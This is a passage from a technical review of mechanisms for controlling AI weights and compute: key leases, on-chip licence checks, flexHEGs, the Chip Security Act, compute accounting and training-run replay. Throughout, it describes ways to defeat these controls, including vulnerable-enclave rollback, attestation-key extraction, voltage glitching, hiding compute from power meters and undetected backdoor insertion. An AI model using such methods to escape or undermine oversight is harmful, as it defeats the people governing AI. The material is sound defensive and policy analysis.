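That refusal would have no effect if the developer kept a readable copy of the weights, which normally come out of training unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready or training inside a trusted execution environment, though they leave the design of such training to others. Protected training would give much stronger assurance, because an outsider would struggle to confirm that the developer had destroyed every copy.

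### Withdrawing an approval

Once a server has the key, it could keep running the model indefinitely. WCM therefore requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. A server that doesn't renew must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

With a one-hour lease, a configuration that lost approval just after a renewal could run for almost another hour. A shorter lease would reduce that delay but make servers more dependent on the broker. If the broker failed for two hours, every server on a one-hour lease would stop, even those with valid approvals. With 24-hour leases renewed every 12 hours, none of them would stop, but a withdrawn configuration could run for up to a day.

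The server enforces the lease on itself, so it needs a clock that the operator can't turn back. When the lease expires, the server also has to erase the key from memory. Siddique warns that marking a lease as expired in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone. The server has to erase the decrypted weights from GPU memory too, because if it still holds them, it may not need the key again.

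An operator might also try to restart an older version of the serving program. Suppose version 4 has a flaw that lets the operator copy the weights, and the developer replaces it with version 5. If version 4's measurement is still on the broker's list, the operator can start version 4, pass every check and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and advise removing a flawed program's access to the key.

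The broker may still accept an old manifest that lists version 4 after a new one omits it, because the signatures on the old manifest remain valid. To prevent this, the broker could number the manifests and reject any with a number lower than the highest it has seen. It would have to store that number where an attacker couldn't reset it by restoring an old backup. The developer could also encrypt each new set of weights with a new key, so a key stolen from an old version wouldn't open later ones.

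Limiting the number of copies requires a further rule, because an operator could start 100 servers and request a single-use challenge for each. If the seed company's approval covered four servers, the broker could issue four leases and refuse a fifth until one expired. A crashed server would count towards the limit until its lease expired, so short leases would help here as well. Two brokers sharing the work would need a common count, since otherwise each might issue four leases.

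Counting servers doesn't limit how much they do, because a server with eight GPUs can answer many more requests than a server with one. In *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security described an earlier prototype for leasing a model to an untrusted borrower. Protected software measured and reported how much computing the borrower did, and the owner had an off-switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The prototype ran on Intel CPUs, and its developers said it was not necessarily ready for deployment because it was slow and vulnerable to certain hardware attacks.

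### Weights that work on one device

Leases suit servers that are usually online. For personal computers and office workstations, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes tying each licensed copy of the weights to a single device through its trusted execution environment, so that the file wouldn't run if copied to another machine. Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers, and Vinjam has patents pending on several parts of their wider design.

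Some argue that personal computers are already fast enough to run large language models. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes up about 38 GB. A computer with Apple's M4 Max chip can read 400 GB a second from memory and has to read roughly the whole model for each token, so it can produce 10 or 11 tokens a second, which is enough for a conversation with one user.

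Tying a model to a device limits each approval to one machine, but it makes approval harder to withdraw. Vinjam and Narukulla list two advantages of local models: they keep working when the vendor is offline, and customers choose when to update them. But a device that never contacts the vendor can't receive notice that its approval has ended. If the vendor required renewal every 30 days, a withdrawn model could keep running for up to 30 days, and a customer who couldn't connect to renew would lose access to an approved model when the period ended.

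Protecting the weights on a personal computer is also difficult. Vinjam and Narukulla list trusted platform modules and Apple's Secure Enclave among the components that can serve as a device's root of trust. These can protect a key, but they are probably too small to hold a 38 GB model. If the computer decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, its owner may be able to copy them from there.

### Stolen hardware keys and escaped weights

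All these schemes rely on the signature on an attestation, and a broker can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted its signing key. In 2025 the academic project TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. OPAQUE points users to research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk, and Omega's design treats them as out of scope. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

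How much this matters depends on who has the machine. Anthropic can choose compute providers that have guarded buildings and want to keep Anthropic's business. A WCM customer, the party the developer wants to restrain, may have the server on its own premises for months. The developer could insist that the server stay in a third party's data centre, but many customers want WCM so that they can control the hardware themselves.

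Attackers can also steal the encrypted file and wait. If the key leaks years later, or someone breaks the encryption, they can read the old weights even if the developer has since changed the key.

A broker can't recall decrypted weights once they leave the protected environment. Refusing to renew a lease would stop the approved servers, but a stolen copy would keep running. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, and that the provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. They were writing about deliberately published weights, but the same is true of stolen ones.

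Key release also controls only weights that are already encrypted. The seed company's fine-tuning job needs the developer's starting checkpoint, so a broker could release the key only to an approved training program, which could encrypt the new checkpoint before saving it. A company that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, so it doesn't need a key.

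## Licences that the chip itself enforces

A company can train a model from scratch without a decryption key, but it needs thousands of AI chips. If each chip stopped working without a current operating licence, the licence issuer could block a run even in a data centre where the company controls everything else. Designs for such chips exist mainly on paper and in simulation. They differ in how hard the licence check is to defeat and in whether the chip can distinguish approved jobs from others.

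### Why the off-switch has to be an expiry date

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, since a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it. For example, a smuggler who moved 10,000 chips to an unknown warehouse could block a regulator's stop signal by unplugging the network cable. But if the chips had expiring licences, they would stop working unless the licences were renewed, and he couldn't forge a renewal without the issuer's private key.

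These licences have the same drawback as leases on decryption keys. A chip whose owner has lost approval keeps running until its licence expires, and shorter licences make honest owners more dependent on the issuer.

### One lock repeated 10,000 times

If a chip has only one lock, an attacker needs to defeat only that lock. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and performs a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

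Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the licence issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work. If a licence allows 1,000 operations and the block has performed 400, it can perform 600 more even if the issuer refuses to renew the licence. Because the block counts operations instead of hours, it doesn't need a clock that the owner might turn back.

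To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the arithmetic circuits around them. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

The locks would take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand of these circuits would need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

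An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block happened to generate a nonce that the licence already covers. Petrie estimates the number of earlier licences by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences a day and five years. His footnote gives the answer as 36 trillion, but the product is 3.65 trillion (his figure would be right with 10,000 blocks per chip). The error does not change the conclusion, because even with 36 trillion old licences, a new nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching one. If 10 billion blocks each generated a nonce every second, the first match would take about 30 million years on average.

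Signing the licences may be harder than checking them. If each of a million chips had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. People could decide which owners to approve, but machines would have to do the signing, so the private key would be in constant use and harder to protect than a key kept offline.

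Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips and, more ambitiously, a state that attacks them openly. One known attack briefly disturbs the chip's voltage so that a security check passes when it should fail. These glitches are unreliable even against one circuit, and here the attacker would need thousands of them to succeed. Another attack edits circuits with a focused ion beam, but the most common beams are too coarse for the smallest features on modern AI chips. An attacker could also, without any tools, write a program that uses only the parts of the chip that have no security block. To prevent this, auditors would have to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip.

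No one has tested the design against any of these attacks in a manufactured chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, praises the design's redundancy but notes that its blocks are exposed across the chip, with no sealed boundary around them. The review classes on-chip metering of this kind as still requiring research and development.

### Firmware, counters and limits on links

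The fastest way to add a licence check is to change a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs on it. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical companion to the work on flexible guarantees, suggests that existing chips could receive firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Many chips already refuse firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and some also refuse older versions, which would stop an owner from reinstalling a version without the licence check.

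But the chip checks the firmware's signature only while starting up. An attacker who times a voltage glitch to that check can make an unprotected chip accept altered firmware. A firmware lock would therefore work better in a country where the authorities can inspect data centres than in a smuggler's warehouse.

The H100 chip already counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. According to Ansari, the think tank RAND suggested adding logic that limits these counts to values set by a licence. He considers this the cheapest option, but also the weakest against an attacker, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. He would use the counters to enforce domestic rules, where data-centre operators cooperate, and stronger hardware where operators may not cooperate.

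An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. If each chip ran at 1% of its normal performance, the seed company's 33-minute fine-tuning job would take 55 hours on the same 64 chips. To finish in 33 minutes without a licence, the company would need 6,400 chips. The slowdown would make large runs impractical but leave enough capacity for an engineer to diagnose a fault or request a new licence.

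Another approach leaves each chip at full speed but lets it work only with a fixed set of other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists this approach separately from licences and compute caps. Large training runs depend on fast links because the chips must keep combining the corrections each calculates for the weights. For the seed company's model, a full set of corrections is about as large as the 140 GB file of weights. A link that carries 900 GB a second could move it in about a sixth of a second, but a link limited to one gigabit a second would take about 19 minutes.

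Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could enforce the limit. Before a job starts, its owner declares which chips will exchange data. Each chip's security processor requests approval for the chip's connections, then sends the key for its outgoing data only to the approved chips. No other chip could read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting 900 GB a second would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and dedicated hardware might reduce that.

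Limits on the links between chips don't affect work that fits inside the permitted group. Eight connected chips could run the seed company's model for customers, or complete its 35 chip-hours of fine-tuning in less than five hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same eight chips about 1,000 years.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

A chip could also run at several speeds between full performance and a stop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) tests ways to do this by restricting a chip's access to its own memory. The results come from a simulation of an NVIDIA A100 running parts of language models.

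Their four preferred controls reduce the size or bandwidth of the L2 cache (a store of frequently used data on the chip), lengthen the delay in reaching it, or restrict access to the smaller memories next to the processing units. The effect depends on whether the chip is processing the prompt, which it does in bulk, or generating the answer, which it does one token at a time. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of prompt processing by 80% but hardly affected answer generation. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed answer generation but hardly affected prompt processing.

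| Change to the simulated chip | Loss of speed in processing a prompt | Loss of speed in generating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | Negligible |
| L2 cache delay multiplied by eight | Negligible | 80% |

The new circuits would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each storing one bit. After a setting changed, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second. Reducing the clock speed of various parts of the chip also worked (by up to 87% in one case), but it slowed other kinds of work too.

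These results show that, at least in simulation, graded throttling could act quickly and add little overhead. They are weaker evidence of its security, because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the circuits. They also don't establish who or what would trigger the throttling. A trusted authority could send a signed message, but the signature would only prevent forgery, and the owner could still block the message. For chips outside the authority's control, it would be safer to start them slow and require a current licence to raise the speed.

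Throttling also suits a service better than a training run. Slowing a chatbot fivefold limits what it can do each hour while staff investigate. But a training run slowed by the same factor still produces the same weights if its owner can wait or use five times as many chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

All these locks have fixed functions, but the rules for AI are likely to change during a chip's life. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let the authorised parties update the rules on chips that owners already have. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would have to pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out.

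The enclosure has to detect an attack and respond before the attacker reaches the chip. Its walls could contain a conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. The enclosure would then erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip by altering thousands of one-time switches. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off.

Cooling makes it difficult to seal an AI chip in a secure enclosure. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry through a wall meant to block all access. Small security processors already come in sealed enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products had the highest rating under the American standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

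The guarantee processor inside the enclosure would enforce a set of rules. One rule might block any operation that would take a training run past 10²⁶ FLOP. Another might prevent further training unless the model had passed a test. The processor might also have to disable the chip if three months passed without an update, and it would accept an update only with enough valid signatures from approved parties.

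Owners could also choose to restrict their own chips. Two rival companies, for example, might each lock their chips to the same compute limit for a year, in a way that both could verify and neither could undo early. This would give the companies some of the security that an outside regulator would provide, without giving a regulator control over their chips.

If a licence or set of rules expired, the chip could fall back to a minimal set of permitted work instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. The baseline could allow small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside, and specific workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a named model with named safeguards. Many chips that only serve approved models might never need a licence.

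However, a permission that nobody can withdraw is risky. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, only days after the model became public. If its original configuration had been on a permanent list, chips could have kept running it after Anthropic built a better classifier. Bugs in the baseline rules would be just as hard to fix, because an owner who benefited from one could refuse the update. A prudent baseline would start very small and add only models that the public can already download, since blocking those on licensed chips would achieve little.

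### A licence to compute and a licence for one run

A general operating licence lets a chip compute without specifying what it may compute. The security blocks in Petrie's off-switch only count operations, so if an approved company used its licensed chips for a forbidden run, the chips would carry it out.

A licence for a signed run has to refer to a manifest, and the hardware has to check that the job matches it. The guarantee processor would need to compute the digests of the code, data and starting checkpoint as they enter the enclosure. It would also need authenticated links with the other guarantee processors in the run, because each chip handles only its own share of the work. Together, the processors would have to keep a running total of the compute used. They could calculate it from receipts, which are signed records of what each chip has computed.

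When a named set of weights loads, the processor would check its digest, along with the system prompt, classifiers and settings in the model configuration. This check works only if the weights can't be moved to an ordinary chip. To prevent that, guarantee processors could encrypt new weights before they leave the enclosure, using keys that only approved devices hold. This would fill a gap in key release, because a model trained from scratch would never exist in readable form outside the enclosures.

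| Licence for | What the hardware must recognise | What it needs besides a licence check |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at all | A valid, unexpired licence | Nothing more |
| One signed run | The run's code, data, starting checkpoint, objective and total compute | A processor that sees the chip's traffic, authenticated links and a shared compute count |
| One model configuration | The weights, prompt, safeguards and settings | A check when the model loads, and encryption that keeps the weights on approved devices |

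Petrie and Aarne suggest a simpler alternative using a general licence, which the issuer could renew only after auditors had seen evidence that the chips' recent work followed the rules. This requires trustworthy records but no processor that can recognise a forbidden run as it starts. With weekly renewals, however, the company could complete the seed company's 33-minute job 305 times before the next audit.

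Even the most capable guarantee processor can't determine the purpose of a job. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them, so the people who sign the manifest have to judge the purpose.

### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. The estimate has two parts. Adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. After a new generation goes on sale, the previous one remains useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI.

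If manufacturers began serious work in January 2027, the transition would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, before the data centres planned for the rest of the decade were complete. CNAS's total estimate is five and a half to eight years, which, as Ansari notes, includes four years after development for the chips to spread.

These figures depend on how fast the industry grows. Old chips lose importance mainly because companies install so many new and faster ones, and if that growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer. They would also continue to work without a lock, so a group that didn't need to compete at the frontier could keep using them until they broke down.

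Retrofitting servers with a guarantee processor would be quicker than building one into the chip. The most promising part to replace is the network interface controller, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. It already handles traffic between servers, often has its own processor and encryption hardware, and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip. A guarantee processor in the controller would be easier to remove, so the enclosure would have to protect the whole server.

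### Location software and the Chip Security Act

The products and laws closest to taking effect concern a chip's location and don't require a licence to use the chip. Nvidia first described its location feature as an optional software update that customers would install themselves. TRT World reports that the feature estimates a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia planned to introduce it on its Blackwell chips.

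An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther from a server than it is, but can't make it seem closer. A smuggler could defeat this location check by extracting the chip's identity key and putting it in a machine near the server, so the check is only as secure as the hardware that protects the key.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since announced it would require its neocloud customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This would help investigators find missing chips, but the announcement, as reported, includes nothing that would make a chip stop working. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which a chip enters a restricted mode if it can't verify that it is near a trusted server.

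The US Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate's annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

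Accounts differ on how much the act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from supporters, says it mandates location verification. But the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify. The quoted text is better evidence than the press release. ZDNet Korea also says the committee's version doesn't force companies to add location tracking or a remote shut-off, and Eastland similarly describes the final version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

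Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Malaysian shell company, for example, installed its chips for inspectors and then shipped them to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use tracking software. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia had also privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, that the tracking was feasible. But tracking a chip is much easier than building one that can't work without a licence, so the industry's doubts would be more reasonable if they were about licensing.

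### Who could switch everyone off

Whoever issues the licences has power over every chip that needs one, and could stop a rival country's hospitals and banks from using their chips as easily as it could stop a dangerous training run. Petrie leaves the choice of issuer open, mentioning domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main remedy is to require approval from several major states.

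If a chip shuts down when its licence expires, requiring more signatures for a renewal means that fewer refusals are needed to shut it down. If all five members of a group must sign, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If three of the five must sign, it takes three refusals. If one signature is enough, no member can shut down a chip alone, but each can approve whatever its own companies want to do.

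Requiring several signatures works better for changes to the rules. If a stricter rule needs the support of three out of five governments and only two support it, the old rule stays in force. Nobody loses the use of a chip unless the old rule expires while the governments are still arguing. The baseline then determines what the chip can still do. The baseline therefore protects against abuse more directly than a long list of signatories does, if it covers the work people can't do without.

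An honest issuer could also cause a shutdown by accident. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that staff have time to repair a broken connection. But the allowance in each security block resets to zero when the power goes off. A data centre that lost both power and its network connection could restart its chips only after someone had carried the new nonces to the issuer and brought back the licences. The nonces for 10,000 chips would take up about 1.6 GB and fit on a memory stick, but the journey might take a day. The American armed services worried about the same problem with permissive action links.

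A thief who obtained the private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests splitting the signing power among several parties, keeping keys in hardened security modules and using different keys for different batches of chips. The last measure is difficult in his design because the public key is part of the chip's physical layout. The manufacturer would have to change a production mask for every new key. It also couldn't replace the key on chips it had already sold, so one theft could permanently unlock a whole batch. Losing every copy of a key would permanently disable its batch, and each backup made to prevent this would be another copy that could be stolen.

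Buyers may also suspect hidden access. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and requiring two to agree on any action, so that one compromised processor couldn't control the chip. These measures could show a buyer that the chip contains no secret off-switch, but they wouldn't reassure a buyer who objects to the published off-switch.

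The same distrust could cost American companies sales. In the Townhall article, a former congressman compares the Chip Security Act and two related bills with a 1998 law that placed commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. He voted for that law and says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without any American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

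Licensing could also win some sales. Petrie and colleagues argue that secure chips could let companies offer advanced models in countries where the risk of theft now prevents it. That seems plausible for a buyer who otherwise couldn't get the chips or the models. But a buyer who can choose between a licensed American chip and an adequate unlicensed one from Huawei has good reason to choose Huawei, and every such sale would add computing power that the licence doesn't control.

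## Checking that the run in progress is the run that was approved

An admission check happens before a run starts and can cover only the manifest and the files it lists, so the run can still depart from its approval later. The seed company's approved script, for example, could keep running past its ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, so the manifest cannot include digests of that data. Long runs also stop and restart when machines fail, and each restart gives the operator a chance to change something.

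Studying the program beforehand doesn't fully solve this. Petrie and Aarne consider having developers declare every operation before the work begins, which suits programs whose steps don't depend on the data. But some language models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, chosen according to the token, so a fixed list can't describe the run in advance. Rice's theorem also limits what anyone can work out about an arbitrary program by reading it, though Petrie and Aarne aren't sure how much this matters for AI chips. Recording the operations as the chips perform them avoids having to predict them.

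### Receipts and the running total

If the chips' receipts (signed records of their work) include digests of the inputs and outputs, an auditor can find the receipt for the step that produced the final weights, then the receipts for that step's inputs, and so on back to the random numbers that training started from. Adding up the computation recorded in these receipts gives the total that went into the weights.

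Chips pass results back and forth, so it is easy to count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000.

The proposed solution is a log with a separate entry for every chip. When a job starts, each chip powers off long enough to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor opens a new entry at zero. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks and keeps the higher figure when both logs have an entry for the same chip. The first chip in the example ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner, for a correct total of 3,000. Weights that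 leave the cluster carry a signed certificate with the full log, so anyone who later combines them with other weights can avoid counting shared work twice.

An entry takes about 28 bytes. The log for the seed company's 64 chips would be less than two kilobytes, and Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips, which normally exchange gigabytes. A record of every operation would be far larger, at perhaps 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000. A running total therefore takes little data, and a guarantee processor could stop the run when the total reached the manifest's ceiling.

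The figure for each chip must still be accurate. The guarantee processor could read it from the chip's performance counters, calculate it from the programs the chip receives, or estimate it from power use. It could also recompute random parts of the results to confirm that the chip performed the declared operations.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because it might contain the results of an earlier run without a record of the FLOP that run used. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect a sample of the data and sign its digest, or that chips accept new data only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, someone who tried to reach 10²⁷ in ten stages would need nine waits, or 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten, or 30 months). The whole scheme is still a sketch, and its log can also miss work on chips that never send their results,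 such as failed attempts at generating training examples.

### What the rest of the data centre was doing

A receipt total covers one set of weights, so it doesn't show whether the same data centre was also training something else. Compute accounting checks for this by adding up all the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done. If the declared work is genuine and too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run, the operator can't have done one there, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

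*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves), the seconds it was active and the number of chips. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieve 40% of it. In 30 days they could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP over 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares this:

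| Use of the chips over 30 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving models to customers | 4,000,000 |
| Approved training runs | 2,400,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 440,000 |
| Declared total | 6,840,000 |
| Remainder | 360,000 |

The remainder is 5% of capacity, enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 years at that rate, so the accounts would be good evidence against a secret frontier run. But the same remainder could hold about 10,000 jobs the size of the seed company's, so compute accounting is much worse at ruling out a small, dangerous fine-tuning job.

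The accounts are also only as reliable as the declarations. At a cloud provider, auditors can compare the allocation logs with customers' bills. A developer with its own data centre has no such bills, and Petrie and Aarne point out that it could report 80% inference and 20% training while using the whole data centre for one training run.

Even honestly reported figures leave doubt about efficiency. If the approved runs in the table could have achieved 50% of peak speed instead of 40%, they needed only 1.92 million chip-hours. The other 480,000 could have gone to something else, which raises the possible remainder to 840,000 chip-hours, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the higher speed. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is to assume that declared work ran efficiently. This is safe for an auditor, but it leaves an honest operator with slow software a larger gap to explain.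 Chips also often repeat operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Every operation uses energy, but an electricity meter can't reliably show whether a chip is doing only the declared work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work is 100 operations, and each could legitimately use 8 to 10 units of energy. The auditor then has to accept a reading of 1,000 units. An operator who does the declared work at 8 units per operation uses only 800, which leaves enough energy for 40 hidden operations at 5 units each.

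Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived the general version of this calculation and measured the ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The bound fell to 5.9% when the auditor could re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. For the data centre in the example, 5.9% of peak capacity would be another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Power readings are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and most of their value comes from being able to repeat the declared work.

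### Replaying samples of a recorded run

Repeating an entire run would cost as much as the original, so most proposals repeat only a sample. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed taking snapshots of chips' memory at random times and storing only their digests in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer produces snapshots that match the digests, along with the code and data that lead from one to the next. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, a method from 2021. *OVIG* (2026) describes how the trainer in that method records the order of the data and the intermediate states so that a verifier can replay selected updates. Later in 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published tools for the related goal of showing which data produced a set of weights, called proof-of-training-data.

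Replaying a random sample of a run's segments is much more likely to catch large alterations than small ones. If someone altered 100 of a run's 10,000 segments, replaying 100 at random would have about a 64% chance of including an altered one, and replaying 300 would have a 95% chance. If only one segment was altered, replaying 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier methods can miss such small changes, since a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

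*SciCheck* (2026) shows how a replay works in practice. The trainer commits to the record of each pass through the data by publishing a root digest before the verifier reveals the random numbers that select the segments to replay. The trainer then can't change the records of those segments without changing the root. For each segment, the verifier receives the starting checkpoint, the order of the data and the recorded final weights, checks them against the root, and repeats the training steps.

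The two results rarely match exactly, even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), which tries to reproduce a GPU's rounding on other hardware, warns that the discrepancies can build up over a run until the weights differ.

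*SciCheck* allows for rounding errors with a tolerance. It measures the error as the distance between the recorded and replayed weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If the weights moved by 1 and the results differ by 0.002, the error is 0.2%. To set the tolerance, the verifier replays segments of a run it knows to be honest and multiplies the largest error by a safety margin. If the largest error is 0.4% and the margin is three, any error below 1.2% would pass. The tolerance also gives a dishonest trainer room for small deliberate changes. Short segments are preferable because rounding errors have less time to grow.

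Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by training a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine and calculates each random number from a seed and its position. It also keeps the order of the data the same regardless of the number of chips. Gensyn published the data, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single volunteer could replay the whole run, so Gensyn hopes that many people will each check a few steps and together cover all of it.

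An exact match gives much stronger evidence than an approximate one, because a single wrong bit reveals a departure from the recipe (or a faulty machine). However, the training software ran about five times slower than standard software on six servers with eight GPUs each, and nearly seven times slower on one server. Computing the digests added about six seconds to every step, although Gensyn thinks moving this work onto the GPU would remove nearly all of this delay. The run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, which is roughly 26,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

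Approximate replay should add less overhead for the trainer. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional replays, and report minimal overhead on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Storage may be the larger burden for bigger models. A thousand checkpoints of the seed company's model would fill 140 terabytes, and a replay also needs the optimiser's state, the extra numbers that training keeps alongside the weights.

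Replay alone detects a departure from the approved run only after it has happened. With staged approvals, the scheduler or key broker could hold back the next stage until sampled segments from the previous one had passed replay. For the seed company's 33-minute job, the whole check would have to be finished before anyone used the new checkpoint.

### Proofs that don't need a replay

A cryptographic proof of training would let the verifier check a run without seeing the checkpoints and data that a replay reveals. The trainer first commits to the data, starting weights and final weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then produces a short proof that applying the declared training procedure to the data and starting weights produces the final weights. The verifier can check this proof in a moment, without repeating the training. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim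 is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

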